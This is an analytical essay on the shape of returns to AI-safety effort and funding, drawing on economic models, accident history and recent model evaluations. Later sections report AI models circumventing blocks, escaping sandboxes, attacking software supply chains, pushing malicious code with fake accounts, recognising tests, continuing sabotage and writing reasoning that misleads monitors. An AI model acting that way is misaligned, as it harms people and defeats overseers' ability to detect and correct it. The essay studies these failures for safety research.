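When a curve has a threshold, the size of a funder's budget can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a funder can support a field on the logarithmic curve or one with the threshold at 5, both now at E = 1. With three units to spend, the logarithmic field gains 4.0 points and the threshold field gains nothing. With four units, the gains are 4.6 and 10 points. A funder who followed the usual advice to put each dollar where it currently does the most good would give all four units to the logarithmic field. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how charitable impact varies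 with spending, calls this rule myopic when returns increase, because an option that starts badly can later overtake the others. A borderline project may then deserve either no money or a large amount.

Increasing returns can even justify gambling. Suppose a donor can bet two units on red at an American roulette wheel, with about a 47% chance of doubling them. In the threshold field, two units achieve nothing, while the bet has a 47% chance of gaining ten points, or 4.7 points on average. In the logarithmic field, the donor should keep the money, because two units gain 3.2 points for certain and the bet gains only 2.2 on average.

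A less reckless version is the donor lottery, in which small donors pool their money and a random draw decides who allocates it. Carl Shulman points out in the essay's discussion that researching where to give takes as much work for a small donation as for a large one, so small donors can have increasing returns even where the field doesn't. He doubts that charity as a whole has increasing returns, partly because people are uncertain how much the projects that do have them will cost. That uncertainty turns a step into a gradual curve, as uncertainty about the difficulty D does.

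Safety funding could soon grow very quickly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much of this money could reach AI safety. In the base case, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, and then stays flat through 2035. The field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it in 2028, about four times the 2025 level, and about $20 billion is unspent by the end of 2032. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast.

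Whether the unused $20 billion matters depends on the curve. Suppose the field has spent $2 billion in total by the end of 2027, an invented figure, and count that as E = 1. If a dollar keeps buying the same amount of effort, the money the field can absorb through 2035 would bring E to about 18, and the other $20 billion would bring it to about 28. That extra $20 billion would lower the risk by 1.3 percentage points on the logarithmic curve, 0.8 or 0.9 on the power law and logistic curves, and 0.2 on the exponential curve. A philanthropist who believes the exponential curve is right therefore has much less reason to build up the field's capacity to spend than one who favors any of the others.

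### When a neglected field is the better choice

Effective altruists often favor *neglected* problems, those that have received few resources. Their argument relies on the logarithmic curve, where an extra unit of resources achieves ten times as much in a field that has received a tenth of the resources.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derives this from his log-uniform beliefs about D. The value of another dollar of research comes to

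kB/E,

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution and k measures tractability. These factors match the scale, tractability and neglectedness that charity evaluators had already been using informally. In a version for fields with other funders, Cotton-Barratt divides by annual spending instead of the total. He applies it to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time the field has spent 100 times as much as today. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22. If annual spending were $50 billion and everything else stayed the same, it would be worth $2.20.

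*Concave and convex altruism* warns that such formulas are elegant enough to look true by definition, although they depend on the assumption that progress is logarithmic. For two otherwise identical fields at E = 1 and E = 100, another unit of effort is worth 100 times as much in the smaller field on the logarithmic curve, about 200 times as much on the power law, and about four billion times as much on the exponential. Extra work is worth more in the smaller field on all three curves, but how much more important the larger field would have to be to make up for this depends on the curve.

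With increasing returns, extra work is instead worth more in the larger field. In the earlier S-curve centered on 10,000 researcher-years with a spread of 1,000, another researcher-year is worth over 35 times as much at 10,000 as at 5,000. *A cause can be too neglected* suggests that rankings of causes should account for how much the funder is ready to invest. A funder who can pay for enough work to get a small field past the flat part of the curve may be right to choose it, while a single researcher may do more good in the larger field.

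Feng expects neglectedness to be a good guide when a program's benefits are modular, additive and independent. Malaria nets are an example, since one family's net is useful whether or not a charity reaches the next village. Research on separate weaknesses of AI models may be similar, but a treaty that needs every major developer to join is not. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticizes effective altruism research for assuming diminishing returns. Broi considers this a better objection to effective altruism's neglect of large institutions than an attack on its core principles.

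Competition gives businesses a reason to expand until their returns diminish, because a firm with increasing returns can lower its prices and take more of the market. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that charities face weaker pressure. A research institute that would become more efficient with more money may never persuade donors to pay for the expansion, so it can remain on the steep part of its curve for years.

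The same essay shows that neglectedness can mislead even if returns diminish everywhere. If two fields have logarithmic returns and one is ten times as important as the other, well-informed funders who share the same values will give it ten times as much money. Another dollar then does equal good in both fields, even though one is more neglected. A new donor should look for fields that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, for example because other funders care less about the people who would benefit.

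Funders also have to decide what counts as part of the field. If E includes only researchers at nonprofits, doubling it may take 1,000 people; if it also includes company staff, doubling it may take 10,000. A funder who believes that a doubling removes two percentage points of risk under either definition will value each researcher ten times as much under the narrow one. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes a related trick, the "cause-stuffing pump", in which an advocate raises a cause's score by widening it to include important problems that almost nobody works on.

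*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) argues that, even with fixed boundaries, it is hard to infer the quality of the remaining opportunities from past investment. For example, the fields modeled by the exponentials with floors of 0% and 15% are equally neglected at E = 10, but another unit of effort is worth about 30 times as much in one as in the other.

### Averaging over curves

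Someone who is unsure which curve is right can calculate the marginal value on each, multiply it by the probability of that curve, and add the results. For example, a funder might give the exponential a 40% chance and the other three smooth curves 20% each.

| Effort | Average value of another unit | Share from logarithmic | Share from exponential | Share from power law | Share from logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
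| 1 | 2.68 points | 22% | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.27 points | 22% | 45% | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.012 points | 48% | 0% | 25% | 27% |

The exponential is this funder's best single guess. If the funder acted on it alone, they would stop well before E = 100, even though there is a 60% chance that more work is still useful at that point. At E = 100, the logarithmic curve accounts for almost half of the average value of extra work, despite having only a fifth of the probability, so the funder should examine the case for that curve most carefully. Refining the exponential's rate would barely affect the decision.

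Averaging the parameters first and then calculating one marginal value gives a different and usually wrong answer. Someone who thinks a threshold lies at either 5 or 15 shouldn't prepare for one at 10, because another unit of effort there does nothing in either case. Smooth curves have the same problem. Suppose a funder gives equal odds to the exponentials with floors of 0% and 15%. At E = 30, another unit is worth 0.099 percentage points on the first and almost nothing on the second, for an average of 0.050. An exponential through the same two starting points with the average floor, 7.5%, gives only 0.014.

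This is because the marginal value doesn't change in a straight line as the floor rises. *Concave and convex altruism* explains that when returns on spending diminish, the impact of the average budget is greater than the average impact of a large and a small one. The reverse is true when returns increase. In the example with the two floors, the curve relating marginal value to the floor is convex, as it is with increasing returns, so using the average floor gives too low an answer.

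An unlikely model can add a lot to the average if it implies a large effect near the current level of effort. Suppose the funder at E = 100 assigns a 5% chance that all four curves are wrong and that the risk instead falls by ten points at a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150, with every position equally likely. This adds 5% × 10/100, or 0.005 points per unit of effort. After the other probabilities are scaled down to make room, the average rises from 0.012 to 0.016 points, and the threshold accounts for 30% of it. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 10,000, its contribution would be negligible.

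A large funder should average the total fall in risk across the curves for the whole step. Going from E = 10 to E = 100 lowers the risk by 6.6 points on the logarithmic curve, 1.3 on the exponential, 4.2 on the power law and 4.4 on the logistic. With the funder's original weights, the average is 3.6 points. Multiplying the average marginal value at E = 10 by 90 units would give a fall of 24 points, more than all the remaining risk.

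### Early work or late work

Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it and spending it a year later. Both plans have paid for the dollar's research by the end of the second year. Spending now adds a chance of having the solution a year earlier, and waiting earns interest at a rate i. If the chance of success per dollar is k/E, a sole funder should spend until kB/E equals i, or

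E = kB/i.

If interest is 3% and k is 1/15 (roughly even odds of a solution before total research grows a thousandfold), total spending should reach about twice the yearly benefit. After that, the funder does better to spend more slowly and let the money grow.

This rule changes with other curves. On an exponential without a floor, every dollar has the same chance of solving the problem while it remains unsolved. If research is worth funding now, it stays worth funding however much has already been spent, so the funder has no reason to slow down. With a known threshold, the funder should either finish the whole project now or wait. Finishing a year sooner gains a year of benefits, B, but gives up a year's interest on the remaining cost. At 3% interest, the project is therefore worth finishing immediately if the remaining cost is less than about 33 years of benefits.

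These rules suit problems whose solutions bring benefits every year, such as fusion. For AI, the timing of work matters most when there is more than one danger. Suppose the world faces the same kind of transition twice, first at E = 10 and later at E = 100, and the curve gives the risk each time. Work done before the first transition lowers both risks, while money saved for the second lowers only that one but can grow in the meantime. Saving is better only if the money grows more than about 12-fold on the logarithmic curve, or about 16-fold on the power law or the logistic curve. On the exponential, it would have to grow more than 500 million-fold, because extra work is practically useless by the second transition. If there is a threshold just above E = 100, early work does nothing for the first transition, so any growth makes saving the better choice.

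## What evidence could show which curve is right?

The four smooth curves in the last comparison start at a 20% risk and fall to 18% when cumulative effort doubles. After a second doubling, they predict risks between 15.1% and 16.2%. Distinguishing the exponential from the logarithmic curve at that point by counting catastrophes would require more than 10,000 separate histories, and we can observe only one. Evidence about the shape of the curve therefore has to come from economic history, accidents in other technologies, and the smaller failures of AI models, which companies can count by the thousand.

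### One history and two unknowns

In the growth model above, the hazard is δ = κ·C^ε·H^−β, where C is consumption and H is the output of safety goods. Much depends on whether ε exceeds β. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner argued from history that it does. World output grew many times over in the past century, and he thinks technological risk grew too, since nuclear winter and engineered pandemics are new dangers. Safety's share of output probably also rose, because people spent almost nothing on such dangers a century or two ago. If the hazard grew even though safety's share held steady or rose, ε must be larger than β.

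Aschenbrenner says he found no good data on safety spending. His evidence that risk has risen is mostly a list of new dangers and the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets by judgment.

Even better data would leave one equation with two unknowns, ε and β. Suppose C and H both grew 20-fold while the hazard grew tenfold. Then 20^(ε−β) = 10, so ε − β is 0.77, but β could have any value. Society can contain the hazard only if (ε − β)/β is below R, the returns to research. Aschenbrenner takes a range of 1/2 to 2 for R from the economists Jones and Romer. The table applies that range to this hypothetical example.

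| β | ε | (ε − β)/β | Can society contain the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 2.6 | No, for any R in the range |
| 0.6 | 1.37 | 1.3 | Only if R is above 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.4 | Yes, for any R in the range |

The same century of growth and danger therefore fits both a model in which catastrophe is certain and one in which people can control the hazard. To tell the two apart, we would need cases in which safety effort changed while consumption stayed the same.

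Aschenbrenner's example of a doomed world has an ε of 3/2, a β of 1/2 and an R of 2. These values make (ε − β)/β exactly 2, so the example lies on the boundary, although he suggests it lies beyond it. His paper treats the boundary as a separate case, in which consumption per person levels off and the hazard stops growing but never falls, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. If R is 1/2, which he considers more realistic, catastrophe is certain once ε is at least 1.5 times β.

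Later estimates of R span an even wider range than his. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published figures that imply an R of about one third for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips. At one third, the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation (ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3) are also on the boundary. At 5, society could contain the hazard unless ε were at least six times β. Aschenbrenner assumes that safety research has the same R as other research because he has no reason to think otherwise.

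The simplest way to estimate R is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that goes into it. If a technology improves by 5% a year while research grows by 10%, the estimate of R is 1/2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this with three statistical methods and explains why all of them can fail. Researchers often don't know which input to count. For computer chess, it could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes R look smaller. Computing power for experiments may also drive progress without appearing in either count.

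Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Progress can also jump, as it did in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks. Measures of effort in AI safety have the same problems, and the output of safety research is harder to measure than the strength of a chess program.

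### Planes, reactors and software

Accident records measure the output directly. For example, Arnold Barnett and a colleague at MIT estimated in 2024 the number of passenger boardings per death on commercial flights.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
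| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Risk fell by a factor of 39, while the total number of boardings since the start of commercial aviation grew perhaps 25-fold. That gives an elasticity a little above one, so each doubling of experience more than halved the risk. A logarithmic curve through the first two rows would have reached zero before 2000, and the data show no sign of a floor yet. But boardings measure experience, not safety effort. Because they grew fairly smoothly, a steady fall in risk of 7% or 8% a year fits the data about as well. Experience curves in manufacturing have the same problem.

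Nuclear power shows how little a few accidents reveal about whether safety is improving. The three best-known severe accidents at power stations are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the time of Chernobyl and have now run for about 20,000, so two of the three accidents came in the first fifth of those reactor-years. This may reflect learning, but at least two of three accidents would fall in the first fifth about 10% of the time even if the accident rate had never changed. Fukushima also destroyed three reactor cores, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three. A calculation that treated the three failures as independent would have put the probability of this near zero.

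Software engineers have fitted curves to falling failure rates since the 1970s, and two of their standard models match curves in the sections above. Goel and Okumoto's model assumes that a program has a fixed number of faults and that testers are equally likely to find each one, so the failure rate declines exponentially with testing. In Musa and Okumoto's model, testers first find the faults that cause the most failures, and the failure rate declines as 1/(1 + ct), a Pareto curve with an α of 1.

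Early data can't show which of these models is right. Suppose a program fails ten times per 1,000 hours and, in both models, the first 1,000 hours of testing halve that rate. After 10,000 hours, the exponential model predicts 0.01 failures per 1,000 hours and the Pareto model predicts 0.9, about 90 times as many.

One data set supports the slower decline. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's software would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing one of those faults hardly improves reliability, and there are a great many of them. If AI models have a similar mix of faults, fixing the visible ones would leave many rare ones, each of which would cause a failure about every two days across a million copies running continuously.

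### What repeated accidents can say about a single catastrophe

Flying became safer largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines applied the lessons. Nobody could do this after an existential catastrophe, so a curve that depends on learning from disasters can't simply carry over to AI. Developers can still learn about large AI accidents from small ones, to the extent that both have the same causes.

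Estimating the rate of the largest disasters from smaller ones also requires an assumption about how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the number of accidents that kill more than x people falls as a power of x. If we extrapolate from accidents that kill more than ten people to those that kill more than a billion, an exponent of 0.7 gives 40 times as many of the largest accidents as an exponent of 0.9. We can't tell which exponent is right from a record with no accident near that size.

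A record of n independent trials without an accident still limits the accident rate to at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

The upper limit that a catastrophe-free record places on risk falls slowly as the record grows. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a civilization-ending nuclear war, which rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. The growth models use a yearly risk of 0.1%. Even 3.7% may be too low a limit, because nobody would be doing this calculation if such a war had happened. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this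 by testing alone.

### Trends across model generations

AI companies now publish failure rates for successive models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, has one of the largest comparisons. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete the final step of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without approval, in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. Given the small counts, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%.

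Other tests in the system card show larger drops. On very hard hacking exercises, Sol made a substantial attempt at a forbidden shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of cases, compared with 19% for Astra.

None of these results gives a point on a risk curve, because OpenAI doesn't report how much more safety work went into Astra. The system card mentions improvements in areas such as training data composition and the grading of the model's behavior, but doesn't quantify them. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so both E and K changed.

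The monitor judged none of either model's attempts to be part of a broader misaligned plan, which is the worst category. The 3/n rule therefore limits the rate of such attempts to about one in 18,000 tasks. A company that ran a million such tasks a day could still have about 55 of these events daily without contradicting the test.

An outside test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showed the opposite trend. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The system card reports that in the institute's tests, Astra did this in 60 of 499 simulations when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer instruction took almost no effort and cut the rate by a factor of 30, while months of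 training may achieve less, a difference that a single total for effort doesn't capture.

Anthropic published a longer series in September 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. The company built simulated tasks that a model could complete only by exceeding its permitted scope. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
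|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox fell fairly steadily, apart from Mythos 5, but severely harmful actions did not. The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. The rise from 21% to 82% could be evidence that safety requirements rise with capability, but Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the series, has a rate less than half that of Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank the models exactly, since an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behavior.

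### An experiment that varied the safety effort

The same investigation also comes closer to measuring a slope. Anthropic had saved a copy of Mythos 5 midway through its training. One branch from that copy became the released model, and another received a wider range of alignment exercises. Some of these exercises set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic then scored each version from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real.

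The saved copy averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the branch with more exercises 2.8. Both branches started from the same copy, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain the gap between them. If we subtract the best possible score of 1, the additional exercises reduced the score from 3.1 to 1.8. The elasticity is then about 0.8 if the branch had twice as many exercises as the released model and 0.2 if it had ten times as many. Anthropic doesn't give the ratio, and the score is a grader's opinion of 12 scenarios, not a probability.

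Mythos 5 also shows how easily noise can hide an effect of this size. Anthropic trained one version with a few early alignment exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The two versions also differed in how the training penalized unnecessary questions, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises.

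### How much effort went in

To turn such results into a curve, we need to estimate E. Stephen McAleese counted the staff of AI safety organizations and estimated about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of about 40% a year. If the field had always grown at that rate, its cumulative effort would double about every two years and would have reached about 3,300 person-years by 2025. That total is slightly below the range of 3,600 to 27,000 quoted earlier.

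At that pace, effort reaches four times its 2025 level in 2029 and ten times in 2032. The four curves from the last comparison differ by about one percentage point at four times the 2025 level and by less than three at ten times. Human research alone will therefore not show which curve is right soon, even if someone could measure the risk.

Spending is harder to add up. Chuzeville's scenario implies about $0.22 billion of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with partners, had reached £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Companies' spending on safety staff and compute may be larger than both, but they publish only partial figures, such as the one week of Anthropic's compute use that Gan cites.

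AI agents now do some of the research too. As in Kokotajlo's forecast, leaving out their work makes each doubling of effort look more effective than it is. If a measure of misbehavior halves while human researcher-years double, the elasticity seems to be one, but if total effort, including AI labor, grew tenfold, it is only 0.3.

### How measured misbehavior can fall while the danger stays

All these tests measure how AI systems behave in situations that researchers designed, but the chance of catastrophe depends on how they behave in situations where they could cause one. Their behavior in the two settings can differ in several ways.

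A model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves at rate m when it detects no test, never misbehaves when it detects one, and detects a share a of the tests. The measured rate is then (1 − a)·m, which falls as detection improves even if m stays the same. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If these shares are used as a, the change would lower measured misbehavior by 19% with no change in m.

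The formula can't easily explain OpenAI's result on internal coding tasks. Astra showed signs of recognizing an evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, a difference that would account for a fall of only 7% in serious flags. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it covers only the suspicions the models wrote down.

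Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's simulated tasks, every severely harmful run included a stated belief that the situation was fake in some way. That belief was correct, so the results could overstate the danger in real use. But in the incident that prompted the study, Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet and still called it a simulation.

UK AISI had its own incident with the same model in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 performed 43 runs, including nine of those 10, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

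UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario with other models, in which newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included the claim that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better. Better training would mean that risk really fell, but it may not have fallen at all if the models only got better at recognizing tests.

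The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies. When a model behaves badly and calls the situation fake, that stated belief may therefore be as much an excuse for the behavior as its cause, which is a reason not to dismiss the behavior.

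Test recognition also seems to be most common where it most weakens the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, and that it did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with high autonomy.

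Flags can fall because a monitor misses more misbehavior, even if models behave no better. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehavior from the reasoning that models write before they act, and according to the system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's, the fall from 73 flags to 34 would come entirely from worse detection. Nobody has shown that detection fell that far, and several of the other tests look at actions instead. But what a monitor reads can greatly change how much it flags. In the September investigation, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

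Tests also miss problems that appear only in situations nobody thought to include. Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 about as well aligned as its predecessor because its tests had never combined an impossible hacking task with mixed signs of whether the situation was real. Anthropic has since added such tasks, but future models may do well on them without being safer in situations the tests still leave out.

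A test that every model passes can hide a trend, because the measured failure rate stays at zero. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case in which any of four models sabotaged safety research, and UK AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

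A lower failure rate per attempt may also matter little if an attacker can make many attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through hidden instructions, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try 1,000 times would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, similarly reported that experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier, but still succeeded. Such progress lowers the risk from casual misuse long before the risk from determined attackers.

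As with more frequent releases, a larger amount of work can outweigh a lower rate of misbehavior. If Astra does three times as much work as Sol did, it will cause about 40% more serious incidents even though its rate of serious misbehavior is 53% lower, and a more capable model may do more harm in each incident.

### Observations that would separate the curves

AI companies can vary safety effort and capability separately, which isn't possible with historical economic data. They could give one copy of a model a baseline amount of alignment training and other copies two, four and eight times as much, then apply the same training to models of different sizes. Comparing the copies would give β in the hazard function δ = a·K^ε·E^−β, and comparing models of different sizes would give ε.

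Suppose, in an invented example, that doubling the training cuts misbehavior from 4% to 3%, and a tenfold increase in capability raises it from 4% to 6%. Then β is about 0.42, ε is about 0.18, and κ = ε/β is also about 0.42. Effort would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every tenfold increase in capability. In the earlier example, capability triples and effort grows by 50% each year, so effort keeps up only if κ is below 0.37. With κ at 0.42, effort would slowly fall behind.

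Researchers could also find the shape by measuring misbehavior at four or more levels of effort. Suppose the misbehavior rate starts at 4% and the first doubling of effort lowers it to 3%. At eight times the original effort, the rate would be 1% under logarithmic returns, 1.7% under a power law, and 0.5% under an exponential without a floor. With 5,000 test runs at each level, researchers could easily tell these apart. They would still need a reason to think that the probability of catastrophe follows the same curve as the misbehavior they measured.

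| Observation | What it would favor | What else could explain it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of effort removes the same number of percentage points | Logarithmic returns | A short stretch of almost any smooth curve | None for AI; airline deaths don't fit |
| Each doubling removes the same share of the risk | Power law | Steady improvement over time, whatever the effort | Airline deaths fit roughly |
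| Each equal addition of effort removes the same share of the risk | Exponential decay | Testers finding the easy faults first | Some software, early in testing |
| Risk stops falling although effort keeps growing | A floor | Effort going to the wrong problems, or a test that can't register further gains | No clear case |
| Misbehavior rises with capability at fixed effort | A requirement that rises with capability | Harder tests, or a change in training | Mythos 5 fits; Mythos 5.1 doesn't |
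| Little change for a long time, then a sudden fall | A threshold or a steep S-curve | A new method, or models that have learned to recognize the test | Astra's fall from 55.4% to zero on one test, with effort unknown |
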